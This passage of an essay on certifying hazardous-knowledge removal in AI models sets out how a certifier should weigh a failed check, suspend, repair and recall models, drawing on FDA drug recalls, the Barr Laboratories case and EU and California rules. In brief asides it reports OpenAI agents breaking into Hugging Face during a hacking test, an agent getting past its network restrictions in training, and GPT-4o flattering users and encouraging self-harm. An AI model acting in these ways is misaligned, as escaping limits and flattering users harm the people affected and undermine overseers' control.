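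Unlike hundreds of batches, twelve models are few enough for the certifier to check them all. Five version 2 models are still unchecked. Even an unconfirmed failure in the next one checked would raise the chance of a defective pipeline from 64% to 95%. If all five passed a single run each, the chance would fall to 7%. Checking all five would answer the urgent question about the models already in use fairly well, but the certifier would still know little about the next model the pipeline produces.

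### When to suspend every model

A 64% chance of a defective pipeline isn't enough information for the certifier to decide what to do. Doctors face a similar problem when they must decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

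Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the standard formula. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating one who doesn't. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

1 / (1 + B/H).

For a pipeline, B is the harm that suspending its models prevents if the pipeline is defective, minus the harm the suspension causes. H is the harm caused by suspending the models of a sound pipeline, including disruption to customers who rely on them.

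| B compared with H | Suspend above | M9 results that justify suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Confirmed failure, if only M6's pass counts |
| 4 times | 20% | Confirmed failure on either count; unconfirmed failure, if only M6's pass counts |
| 9 times | 10% | Any failure |
| 99 times | 1% | None needed |

The last row is a useful check against exaggerating the stakes. With a threshold of 1%, the certifier should have suspended the models even after three straight passes, because the chance of a defect was still 1.6%. Similarly, a certifier that approved the pipeline when the chance of a defect was 10% can't easily justify suspending models at 2%. The certifier should set the threshold before issuing the first certificate and use it for both approval and suspension.

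For version 2, a threshold of around 20% seems reasonable. Misuse of biological knowledge could cause far more harm than an outage, but most deficient models will probably never contribute to an attack, so the expected harm from a few more weeks of service is much smaller than the worst case. At that threshold, the certifier should suspend the version 2 models as soon as it has ruled out a simple test error for M9, because the chance of a defect is already 39% after the unconfirmed failure. If customers can switch to M2 or M4 in the meantime, H is smaller and the case for suspension is stronger.

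Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice. If the certifier's estimate of the harm from a defective pipeline already allows for the 40% of the pipeline's models that turn out sound, the certifier should not lower the estimate again because a particular model might be sound.

Their formula can also account for how well a treatment works. Suspending a hosted model stops nearly all further use, but removing the download page for M11 does little about existing copies, so the benefit is smaller and the threshold higher. The higher threshold does not make M11 less worrying. The developer could have prevented the most harm earlier, before publishing the weights. If it plans to publish another version 2 model, delay has little downside and prevents irreversible harm, so even an unconfirmed failure should stop the release.

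The suspension need not cover every model. Wolin found that harm to Barr's shareholders and employees did not outweigh public health, but he refused to shut the company down. He halted 24 products but let it keep selling another 15 if it retested existing batches and made new ones under his rules. Pink Sheet reports that Barr went on shipping 34 products in all. A certifier could similarly suspend version 2 models and leave version 1 models in service while it checks M1, M3 and M5. It would extend the suspension to version 1 only if the evidence pointed to a fault that both versions share.

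Nuclear regulators have been more tolerant of single failures. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried out a new index of how well power plants' safety systems perform, one criterion of success was that a single component failure, with nothing else wrong, should rarely push the index over its first threshold (NRC, 2002). This protects plants from false alarms, and it makes sense for a pump if others can take over. But no other model makes up for a failure in M9, because anyone who gets the hazardous knowledge from M9 doesn't need a second deficient model.

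### Are the inputs only guesses?

A developer facing suspension could fairly object that the certifier invented the 10%, the 2% and the 60%, and that the calculation is no better than those inputs. But without the calculation, the certifier would still have to decide whether to suspend the models, and applying the ten-percent rule would also require a judgment about whether four checks are enough.

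Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a method for assessing safety-critical software when evidence is limited. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in a certain range, and then finds the most pessimistic answer consistent with those beliefs.

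The same approach can remove the assumed 60% rate for a defective pipeline from the calculation. If that rate could take any value, the chance of a defect after M9's confirmed failure is at most 44% if all three passes count and at most 64% if only M6's does. The original answer of 64% was therefore already close to the worst case, so a developer can't accuse the certifier of hiding a more alarming one. The developer could argue for a lower figure, but would have to argue that the defect was either much milder or much more severe.

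Caution of this kind requires many more successful runs. Salako and Muhammad compare how many a program needs before an assessor can be about 99% sure that it will handle its next 46 tasks without failing. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 successes in a row. The worst-case method, which starts from only partial beliefs, needs between about 39,000 and 47,000. If the program fails once, the totals rise to 9,229 for the first assessor and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 for the worst-case method. No developer will make that many models, so confidence in a pipeline has to come mainly from inspection and close testing of each model.

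Salako and Muhammad also found that beliefs can be too vague to support any claim. If an assessor gives some probability that a program is perfect but has no beliefs about how bad it might be otherwise, one failure reduces the guaranteed reliability to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. A certifier that defined a sound pipeline as one that never produces a deficient model would be in a similar position, since M9 would prove the pipeline defective. This is why the certificate needs to include the 2%.

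The calculation also assumes that the passes of M2, M4 and M6 are independent evidence, and varying the three figures does not test that assumption. If the same weakness in the test let all three through, their passes are much weaker evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests (2022)* extends the worst-case method to related test results, including records with some failures. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly. A developer should be wary of raising this against the certifier, because discounting the passes makes the pipeline look worse.

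Certifiers can replace some of the guesses with measurements. Nuclear regulators use operating records to estimate how often faults normally occur. *Integrated Industry Indicator* (Rasmuson, 2002) used records from 1988 to 2001 for rare events and shorter periods of at least three years for common ones, choosing periods with no clear trend, and then updated these estimates with current data. Certifiers have no such archive yet. They could start one by publishing every check result and asking developers to train small models with deliberately faulty filters to see how many come out deficient.

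Until then, the certifier and the developer should agree on the inputs when they agree on the acceptance limit. If they wait until a model has failed, the developer will argue for a starting chance of 1% and the certifier may be tempted to use 30%. After M9's confirmed failure, a starting chance of 1% rises to 14%, and one of 30% rises to 87%.

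## Repair, prevention and the status of the certificate

While the version 2 models are suspended, the developer has to decide what to repair. It could change M9 until M9 passes and leave the pipeline alone, or it could repair the pipeline, which would do nothing for M9. Only some of these repairs justify giving a certificate back.

### Correction, corrective action and preventive action

The FDA's *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009) defines corrective action as removing the cause of a detected fault so that the fault doesn't recur, and preventive action as removing the cause of a fault that hasn't happened yet. The industry calls the pair CAPA. A correction fixes the faulty item but leaves the cause in place.

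In *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, an FDA training talk for medical device makers, agency official Joe Tartal explains the difference using a misspelled word on one of his slides. The last column applies the difference to M9.

| Response | Tartal's slide | M9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Change the word | Train M9 not to answer the questions it failed |
| Corrective action | Add spell-check to the way he prepares slides | Repair version 2 of the filter |
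| Preventive action | Add spell-check after seeing another group's mistakes, before making any himself | Look for the same gap in other topics |
| Check that the action worked | Make sure spell-check hasn't changed words that were right | Test with new questions, and test general ability |

The last row was a legal requirement for device makers. FDA training slides quote the rule, which required a company to show that its action "is effective and does not adversely affect the finished device". The FDA has since rewritten the device rules around an international standard in its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). For drugs, the Q10 guideline similarly recommends that a company set its criteria before making a change and confirm afterwards that the change met its aims and did no damage.

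### Training the answers away

The easiest response to M9's failure is to fine-tune it until it gets the 500 questions on the failed test wrong. This is a poor fix and also spoils the test. Suppose M9 then scores 25% on those questions but still scores 41% on others. If the certifier reuses all 500, M9 will pass with 25%. If it reuses 250 and writes 250 new ones, M9 will average 33%, which is still under the 35% limit.

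The certifier therefore has to retire every question that the developer has seen. To find the gap in the filter, the developer needs to know which topics M9 knew, but the certifier can share those topics without handing over the questions. Even so, the retest plan described earlier uses up to 4,000 fresh questions (eight runs of 500 each), and the public WMDP biology set has only about 1,300.

A more serious developer might run another round of unlearning on the whole subject. This would probably hide more than the 500 answers, but it is still a correction, because the next model will go through the same filter. Tartal says that when he audited companies that responded to one problem after another by retraining their staff, he began to doubt that they had investigated the causes. A developer who responds to every failure with more unlearning deserves the same suspicion.

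### When only retraining will do

Casper and colleagues conclude that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier mostly support this conclusion, especially O'Brien and colleagues' direct comparison, in which filtering withstood fine-tuning that undid the effects of an unlearning method.

Retraining on filtered data works only as well as the filter, and OpenAI found that filtering did little to reduce gpt-oss's knowledge of biology. If M9's developer retrains before it understands the failure, it could spend a great deal of money on a model with the same problem.

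How much retraining M9 needs depends on when it learned the material.

| Cause | Corrective action | Remedy for M9 |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier puts back documents on a dangerous topic | Improve the classifier, or drop it and lose more harmless documents | Retrain from scratch |
| The keyword list misses a topic | Add the terms and search all the data again | Retrain from scratch |
| The engineer's script skipped a data source | Make the script stop if any source has not gone through the filter | Retrain from scratch, unless M9 read that source late in training |
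| The medical texts contain hazardous material | Filter all later training data too | Return to the copy saved before the medical texts, if that copy passes the relearning test |

In the last case, the developer only has to repeat a short stage of training. In the others, the material was in the pretraining data. Developers usually mix their data sources, so there is no saved copy of the model from before it was trained on that material.

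If the knowledge entered M9 during pretraining, the certifier should treat a patched M9 as deficient unless it passes tests much harder than the one it failed, and on current evidence it probably won't pass them. A developer will be tempted to patch M9 rather than retrain it, and to repair the filter for future models, because running a better filter costs very little compared with retraining.

Casper and colleagues also warn that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run. M9's developer can reduce this risk by first training a small model on the newly filtered data. If the small model fails the relearning test, the developer avoids paying to train a large one on the same data.

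### Repairing the pipeline

M9 acquired hazardous knowledge and still passed its developer's release tests. Corrective action has to address at least these two failures. A developer that improves its filter but keeps release tests that M9 could pass is relying on the new filter being perfect.

Repairing the filter also does not fix the models that already went through it, so M7 and M12 are still version 2 models after version 3 exists. Barr made a similar mistake when it cited its improved procedures as a reason to trust its older work. Judge Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that studies and batch releases based on bad investigations were invalid, and that "Reliance on faulty methods cannot be cured by subsequent compliance."

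The work continues even if the developer retires M9. Under the Q10 guideline, a company that discontinues a product should continue corrective and preventive action and should consider what is still on the market and which other products the fault might affect.

Prevention starts with finding out why the filter missed this topic. If the keyword list lacks the right terms because the documents used to build it barely mentioned the topic, it may lack terms for other topics for the same reason. The developer could have a specialist list the dangerous topics without looking at the filter, and then check how many documents the filter catches on each. A topic with almost no catches is either rare on the internet or missing from the keyword list.

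Other developers may have the same gap. Tartal advises device makers to search the FDA's public databases of recalls and adverse events for problems with competitors' products, because a competitor's failure can prompt a preventive action. Certifiers could keep a similar public record of failed checks. But if it named the topic that version 2 missed, readers would learn which dangerous subject to ask M11 about, and anyone can download M11. The certifier should publish the kind of fault and share the topic only with other developers and certifiers.

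### Proving that the repair worked

New questions are necessary but not enough. A model that answers three-quarters of the questions on one topic correctly and guesses on the other four topics averages exactly 35%, so a repair that removed most of M9's knowledge could leave one topic largely intact and still pass. The certifier should also set a limit for each topic, based on the scores of its clean reference models.

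The attacks have to be new as well. Training against simulated attacks did not protect O'Brien and colleagues' unlearned model from fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text. If the developer knows exactly which fine-tuning text the certifier will use, it can make M9 resistant to that text alone. Developers can reasonably object if their model fails because of an attack nobody told them about, so a sensible compromise is for the certifier to publish the types of attack and the budget but keep the text, its format and the random seeds secret. For a repaired model, the published types should include at least one that the certifier did not use the first time.

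The certifier also has to check what the repair damaged. A filter strict enough to catch everything on a topic may also remove what doctors need to know about vaccines or infections. A test of general ability could miss this loss, so the certifier should include questions on the harmless subjects closest to the new filter terms.

These checks test only one model, and the certifier needs several to show that the pipeline works again. To bring products back, Barr had to make three consecutive batches of each and submit the results. Three is also reasonable for the twelve-model example. Suppose the certifier thinks there is a 30% chance that version 3 is defective too. With the error rates assumed earlier, that chance falls to 11% after two models each pass one run, and to 6% after a third does. The certifier approved the original pipeline at 10%, so three passes restore about as much confidence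 as it had then. If the certifier tests each model eight times and judges it by its highest score, two models are enough.

At least one of the models should be as large as M9. Wolin pointed out that drug makers often get approval based on a smaller batch, and that problems may appear only in full production.

### What can happen to the certificate

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, gives a certifier four options once it has confirmed a fault. The certifier can continue the certificate under conditions such as more frequent checks, reduce what it covers, suspend it until the client has fixed the problem, or withdraw it. These options could also apply to the twelve models.

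| Status | When it fits | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Kept under watch | No sign of a fault in the steps that both versions share | M1–M5 |
| Suspended | M9's cause is still unknown | M6–M8, M10–M12 |
| Narrowed | The cause turns out to be version 2's classifier | The pipeline certificate now covers only version 1 |
| Withdrawn | Confirmed failure | M9 |
| Restored | The model or the new version has passed the tests for a repair | Any version 2 model that passes, and version 3 |

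Narrowing the certificate would leave M6 and the other version 2 models uncertified, although some of them may be sound. The certifier can instead test each one and certify those that pass. After M9's confirmed failure, an unchecked version 2 model has about a 33% chance of being deficient. Passing the eight-run test lowers this to about 0.5%, or to about 5% if there is a 10% chance that all eight runs share a blind spot. The certifier accepted about an 8% chance that any given model would be deficient when it first approved the pipeline, so it has little reason to refuse models that pass. Drug makers can't test every tablet in a batch this way, because a tested tablet can't be sold.

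### Barr's remedy

Wolin halted 24 of Barr's products and left another 15 on sale under conditions. He refused to order a general shutdown because injunctions, he wrote, are meant to prevent future harm, not to punish past violations, and Barr had already made many improvements. Barr had to validate how it made the products in both groups. The order gave it ten business days to propose a schedule and a year to finish the studies, Pink Sheet reported.

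The two groups are a good precedent for M9's developer. The version 2 models resemble the 24 products, because the evidence against their process is strong. The version 1 models are closer to the 15 products that stayed on sale while Barr had to prove that it made them properly.

Barr also argued that the FDA had approved its procedures when it approved its drug applications. Wolin answered that such an approval "cannot shield a process that generates failures", and that firms must correct any process that proves inadequate in practice. A developer can't use its certificate as evidence for M9 either, though it will be tempted to. The certificate was a prediction that models from this pipeline would be sound, and M9 is evidence against that prediction.

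Wolin accepted that Barr had improved but doubted that the improvement would last. The company's problems had persisted through at least four years of FDA criticism, and it began its overhaul only under threat of a lawsuit, so he could not be confident that its new attitude was genuine. Some of the methods he condemned were still in Barr's written procedures, and its employees had defended them in court.

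Courts judge whether a company is likely to offend again by factors including whether the violation was isolated, whether the company admits it was wrong, and whether it stopped voluntarily. A certifier could use the same factors to choose between suspending and withdrawing the pipeline certificate. If M9's developer reported an early sign of the problem itself and handed over every test run, suspension is enough. If it hid failed runs, the certifier can no longer trust the production records that the certificate is based on, and should withdraw the certificate even if the filter is easy to repair.

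### Conditions for getting a certificate back

Barr and the FDA settled the case with a consent order, which Wolin approved in November 1994. The order covered 154 products, most of which Barr had voluntarily suspended before the court ruled. Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported* describes the order's terms in detail, and most of them can easily be adapted to model certification.

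| Consent order | Equivalent for M9's developer |
|---|---|
| Before starting a study of a voluntarily suspended product, list every bad result since January 1988 from the same or a similar process | List every failed run for every model from the pipeline |
| Supply the investigation of each bad result, or the reason there wasn't one | The same |
| Submit studies of three consecutive batches and certify that they include every test result | Submit every run on the first version 3 models, with the same certification |
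| For two years after approval, report every bad result except documented laboratory errors | Report every failed release test or relearning test, with the same exception |

Barr had to report a bad result within three working days of finding its cause, or within 30 days of getting the result, whichever came first. The second deadline matters more because without it a company could delay a report for as long as it failed to find a cause. Barr also had to report results whose cause was inconclusive, which a company would most want to ignore.

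A two-year reporting duty may be too short for AI. A drug maker can produce many batches in that time, but a developer might make only four large models. The certifier could instead keep the duty in place until, say, ten more models have gone through the pipeline.

The order also raised a practical problem. The FDA undertook to review only twelve validation studies a year, so reviewing all 154 products would have taken nearly thirteen years. Barr said it was working to bring back the products that offered consumers the most value, and it had reintroduced twelve since May 1993. Developers may make similar choices about suspended models. If M12 is popular, its developer will probably pay to have it tested, and retire M7. A certifier that suspends six models at once therefore needs enough staff and computing to test them promptly. Otherwise the suspensions will become withdrawals without anyone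 having decided to withdraw the certificates.

### What the law requires

In September 2026, California passed two laws on outside checks of AI. The first gives a state agency until January 2028 to take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The second requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

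An earlier version of SB 813 went much further. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, private organisations would have certified models and would have had to decertify any that did not meet their requirements. The Attorney General could have revoked a certifier's status, for instance if its plan was materially misleading. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to fight decertification and put certifiers under pressure not to decertify.

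The official summary of the enacted SB 813 mentions neither decertification nor the presumption. The penalties in the summary of AB 1405 apply to auditors. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer it to the Attorney General. Neither summary covers what an auditor should do about a model that has failed. For now, the rules for suspending or withdrawing a removal certificate would have to come from the contract between the certifier and the developer. The contract should include them before the first check, because a developer whose model has just failed has no reason to agree to them.

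### Broad holds in 2026

Two leading AI companies have put broad holds on their own work while dealing with a fault of uncertain extent. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

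These faults were in how agents behaved, not in what models knew, and none of the pauses concerned hazardous-knowledge removal. The companies still faced the same choice as M9's certifier. They knew of particular incidents but not how far the problem extended, and they stopped more than the incidents alone could justify.

Ending such a hold is harder than starting it. In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past its network restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The July incident may have had a different cause, but OpenAI was the judge of its own confidence both times. Barr, by contrast, could bring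 back a suspended product only after submitting a study that the FDA accepted.

### Who should decide

The Q10 guideline notes that regulations require a drug maker's quality unit to be independent, but the unit's members still work for the company. Wolin had little confidence in Barr's quality unit, where an employee with no scientific training had the final sign-off on failure investigations.

M9's developer should choose the repair, because it knows its pipeline best and will pay for the work. But it should not judge whether the repair succeeded, because it could save the cost of a training run by concluding that a patch is good enough, and it might sincerely come to believe that conclusion.

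The certifier also has an interest in the result, because it approved the pipeline, so a failure reflects badly on it, and the developer is probably its customer. ISO/IEC 17065 addresses part of this conflict by requiring that whoever makes the certification decision did not carry out the evaluation. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they take part in its audit. An earlier version would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit, which would have been better protection because an auditor can easily wait a few weeks before applying.

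An investigator's judgment is harder to separate from its funding. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the model METR used came from the same family as the attacking models. An investigator in that position depends on the company's goodwill to finish the job, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong.

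Payment worked better under the Barr order. The FDA billed Barr for its reviews at rates set in the order, such as $59 an hour for laboratory work, and Barr could not choose the inspectors or cut off their funds. A certifier could likewise collect a deposit from each developer when it issues a certificate. The deposit would be large enough to pay for one full investigation and the retests.

The order also let Barr appeal if the FDA's district office rejected a validation study, first to the agency's drug center and then to court. M9's developer should have a similar right of appeal, to people who had no part in issuing the certificate or testing the model. The suspension should stay in force until they decide, because otherwise the developer could keep a deficient model in service by appealing.

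## Recall and withdrawal of models the developer still hosts

Even with its certificate suspended, M9 will keep answering customers until its developer takes it out of service, which is easy to do for a hosted model. Recalling a drug is harder, because the bad tablets may already be in warehouses, pharmacies and people's homes. The FDA therefore divides a recall into separate tasks, most of which apply to M9.

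### Recall and withdrawal

In eCFR's *Title 21*, the FDA distinguishes a recall from a market withdrawal by how serious the violation is. A recall is a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action, such as seizing it. A market withdrawal involves a minor violation or none, as in routine stock rotation. The European Union's AI Act instead distinguishes recall from withdrawal by how far the product has moved through the supply chain.

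| Term | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Removing or correcting a product with a minor fault or none | Preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market |
| Recall | Removing or correcting a product with a serious fault | Getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it |

The European meanings suit models better. Refusing new customers for M9 would be a withdrawal, and switching it off for existing customers would be a recall.

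The FDA's distinction between recalls and market withdrawals is still useful, because M9's developer could retire the model in a routine upgrade and never mention the failed check. Under Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 7*, the FDA lists every recall in a weekly public report but leaves out market withdrawals. A firm that believes it is making a market withdrawal should consult the agency if the product seems deficient and the reason for removing it isn't clear. M9's certifier should likewise decide whether the removal is a recall or a withdrawal.

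Drug recalls are usually voluntary. The FDA requests one only in urgent situations, and if the firm refuses, it can seek seizure or go to court, as the government did over Barr's batches. A private certifier has no such power. It can withdraw the certificate and tell people why, but only the developer or a regulator can take M9 out of service.

### How dangerous is M9?

A committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard of a recalled product. It considers whether anyone has been hurt, who is most at risk, and how serious and how likely the harm is. The agency then assigns a class:

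- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- Class II: it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: it is not likely to cause harm.

A certifier should put a confirmed failure in the top class even though the probability of an attack is small. A literal reading of these definitions would put M9 in Class II, because hardly any of its users want to build a weapon, but that would put a remote chance of mass deaths in the same class as a temporary rash. The classes work for drugs because a bad tablet mostly harms the person who takes it, whereas one user of M9 could harm thousands of people who don't use it.

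The recall class mainly determines how thoroughly a firm carries out the recall, and a thorough recall takes little effort when the developer still hosts the model. This classification is therefore not the kind of exaggeration that would justify suspending every model.

### Reaching every user

The first part of an FDA recall plan is the recall's depth, meaning how far down the supply chain it goes. A recall may stop at wholesalers, continue to shops or reach the people who use the product. M9 has a similar chain, from the developer's direct customers to the companies that build products on M9 and the people who use those products. If the developer switches off M9, they all lose access to it at once.

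Some models derived from M9 could remain in use after the developer switches it off. Customers may have fine-tuned M9 through the developer's own service, and those versions may run under other names on the same servers. Other companies may have trained smaller models on M9's answers, which the developer can't switch off. The developer should keep a list of both, much as the FDA advises drug makers to keep distribution records for longer than the product's shelf life.

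The notice to customers should be short. The FDA wants recall notices to identify the exact product and lot, explain the reason and the hazard, and tell recipients what to do, without any promotional material. M9's notice would give the version's checksum and name a replacement, but should not identify the topic of the dangerous knowledge in M9.

The firm then checks whether the recall worked. The FDA has five levels of effectiveness checks. The firm contacts everyone who received the product at Level A, between 10% and 100% of them at Level B, 10% at Level C, 2% at Level D and no one at Level E. Contacting thousands of pharmacies takes a lot of work, but M9's developer can easily use Level A because a script can try every address at which M9 was available. The server logs, which the certifier should see, will show whether any machine has loaded the file since the shutdown.

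Public warnings about models need more care than those about drugs. The FDA reserves public warnings for urgent situations where other ways of preventing use seem inadequate. Patients who hear that a drug is dangerous will want to stop taking it, but a warning about M9 would also reach anyone looking for a model with hazardous knowledge. The developer should therefore switch M9 off before announcing the problem. The FDA also delays some notices that could alarm patients before they have spoken to a doctor. For M9, the delay should last only hours or days, because companies are relying on a certificate that may be wrong.

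A drug recall ends when the firm has made all reasonable efforts to remove the product and the FDA can reasonably assume that it is gone. Until then, the firm usually reports every two to four weeks on how many customers it has notified, how many have replied and how much product it has accounted for. M9's recall could be over in a week. Ending it would not restore the certificate, and M9's weights could still be stolen from the developer's disks.

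### Three working days

A drug maker has three working days to report a bad result on a distributed batch to the FDA, unless it invalidates the result first. That deadline can come long before the firm decides on a recall. The firm sends a follow-up report when it finishes investigating.

The rule applies even if the firm doesn't know the cause and hasn't confirmed the failure. This is the rule's most useful feature, because a firm that could wait for its retests would have a reason to prolong them.

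If the certifier gets M9's score on a Monday, it can finish most of the laboratory checks by Thursday. If it finds no error by then, it should report the result, marked as unconfirmed, to the people who rely on the certificate. The contract should hold the developer to the same deadline when a released model fails one of the developer's own tests.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, so the Commission will have to adapt those definitions to the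 underlying models.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the milder powers of the Commission's AI Office, which can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can comply with the Act. The Georgetown research centre CSET (2025) notes that regulators will presume that companies following the Code are in compliance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic voiced support for the Code, while Meta declined to sign. Signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk but must do so in advance.

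The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on severe risks. If a model's risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling it "as necessary", adding safeguards and reassessing the risks. They must also include a safety margin to account for tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, so a developer can't treat a score just under the limit as proof of safety.

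The Code's incident-reporting deadlines would hardly help with M9, because they apply only after an incident and M9 has only failed a test. Signatories have two days to report that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. A signatory would have to update its report on M9 if the failed test undermined the case that the model's risks are acceptable, but only "within a reasonable amount of time". The drug rule is much stricter, since its three-day deadline can start before anyone is hurt.

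The Commission appears to have used only its mildest power so far, the formal request for information. The AI Office sent the first requests to providers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

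The threat of a recall became public on 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, as saying that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself.

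The Commission may not have enough people to test many models. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. The Commission will therefore probably depend on outside testers to find models like M9, so a certifier's report could prompt it to act.

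### What to do with M9

M9's developer can switch it off, replace it, restrict it to vetted users or filter its answers. All four reduce the danger, but M9 was certified as not having the hazardous knowledge in its weights, and restricting access or filtering answers leaves the weights unchanged.

| Measure | What customers lose | Hazardous knowledge in the model they use |
|---|---|---|
| Switch M9 off | The whole service | No model in use |
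| Replace it with M2 or M4 | The abilities of a larger, newer model | Probably absent |
| Go back to an earlier version of M9 | Recent improvements | Absent only if it entered M9 later |
| Restrict M9 to vetted users | Access, for everyone else | Still there |
| Filter its answers | Some harmless answers | Still there |

M2 and M4, the two version 1 models that passed their checks, are the best replacements. Under the earlier assumptions, each has about a 3% chance of being deficient even after M9's confirmed failure. M6 also passed, but it is a version 2 model like M9, and its certificate is suspended.

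Restricting M9 to vetted users greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse it. Restricted access makes sense for a hospital that has built a tool on M9 and can't change models overnight. The FDA similarly advises that a recall plan should consider whether essential products will remain available. The hospital still has to know that it is using an uncertified model.

An output filter is a second program that reads each answer and blocks dangerous ones. It is a safeguard on a hosted model because users can't remove it, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy of the weights can easily disable it. If someone stole M9's weights, or the developer later released them, whoever had them would get the hazardous knowledge without the filter.

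European rules don't make the same distinction. The Code lists filtering of training data, filtering of answers and access for vetted users as examples of safeguards that can make a model's risk acceptable. M9's developer might therefore satisfy the Commission with a good output filter even though its removal certificate was still false. Neither judgment is wrong, because the Code covers risk and the certificate covers what is in the weights. If the developer wants credit for the filter, the certifier could issue a different certificate for the filtered service. That certificate would lapse if anyone obtained the weights.

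A filter can also make M9 look repaired when it is still defective, if the certifier retests it only through the public service. Certifiers should copy the Code's protection against this, which requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

The developer has to protect M9's weights even after switching the model off, because the Code's security commitments last until the developer securely deletes a model or makes its weights public. The weights are also evidence, so the developer should keep one well-protected copy until the case is closed and any appeal is over.

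### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is the best-known reversal of a hosted model. Casper and colleagues report that after an update in April 2025, outside evaluation found the model excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. OpenAI says it first changed the model's standing instructions, then took about a day to restore the previous version. The new instructions, like a filter on M9, were a quick way to limit the damage without removing the cause.

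The rollback worked because the fault came from an update only days old, so the previous version didn't have it. M9 is probably different. If its hazardous knowledge came from the pretraining data, every version of M9 has it, and going back one version would give customers the same defect. An earlier version therefore has to pass the relearning test before it goes into service.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 holds on their own work are less useful for judging how a withdrawal affects users, because they mainly stopped training and testing. Customers may have built products around the behavior of a model in service, and a replacement can break instructions that worked before. M9's customers may also need what it learned from the medical texts, which were not used to train M2 and M4. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within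 days because of complaints. OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, but a developer that removes a popular model for safety should expect the same pressure to restore it.

Preparation makes a reversal easier. FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022) advises firms to name the people responsible, draft the notices in advance and consider practising with mock recalls. An AI developer could rehearse by moving a small share of M9's traffic to M2 for an hour and seeing what breaks. The developer also needs a certified model ready to take over and enough servers to run it.

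### Before the failure is confirmed

The retests of M9 may take weeks, and the developer will argue that nobody should lose service over one noisy score. But according to the FDA, an out-of-specification result may be a sign that a distributed drug is faulty, and a drug firm can start a recall before it finishes investigating.

The earlier assumptions also give the chance that M9 itself is deficient, rather than the whole pipeline.

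| Evidence about M9 | All three passes count | Only M6's pass counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before its check | 3% | 5% |
| After failing, whatever the score | 45% | 60% |
| After scoring 41% | 83% | 90% |

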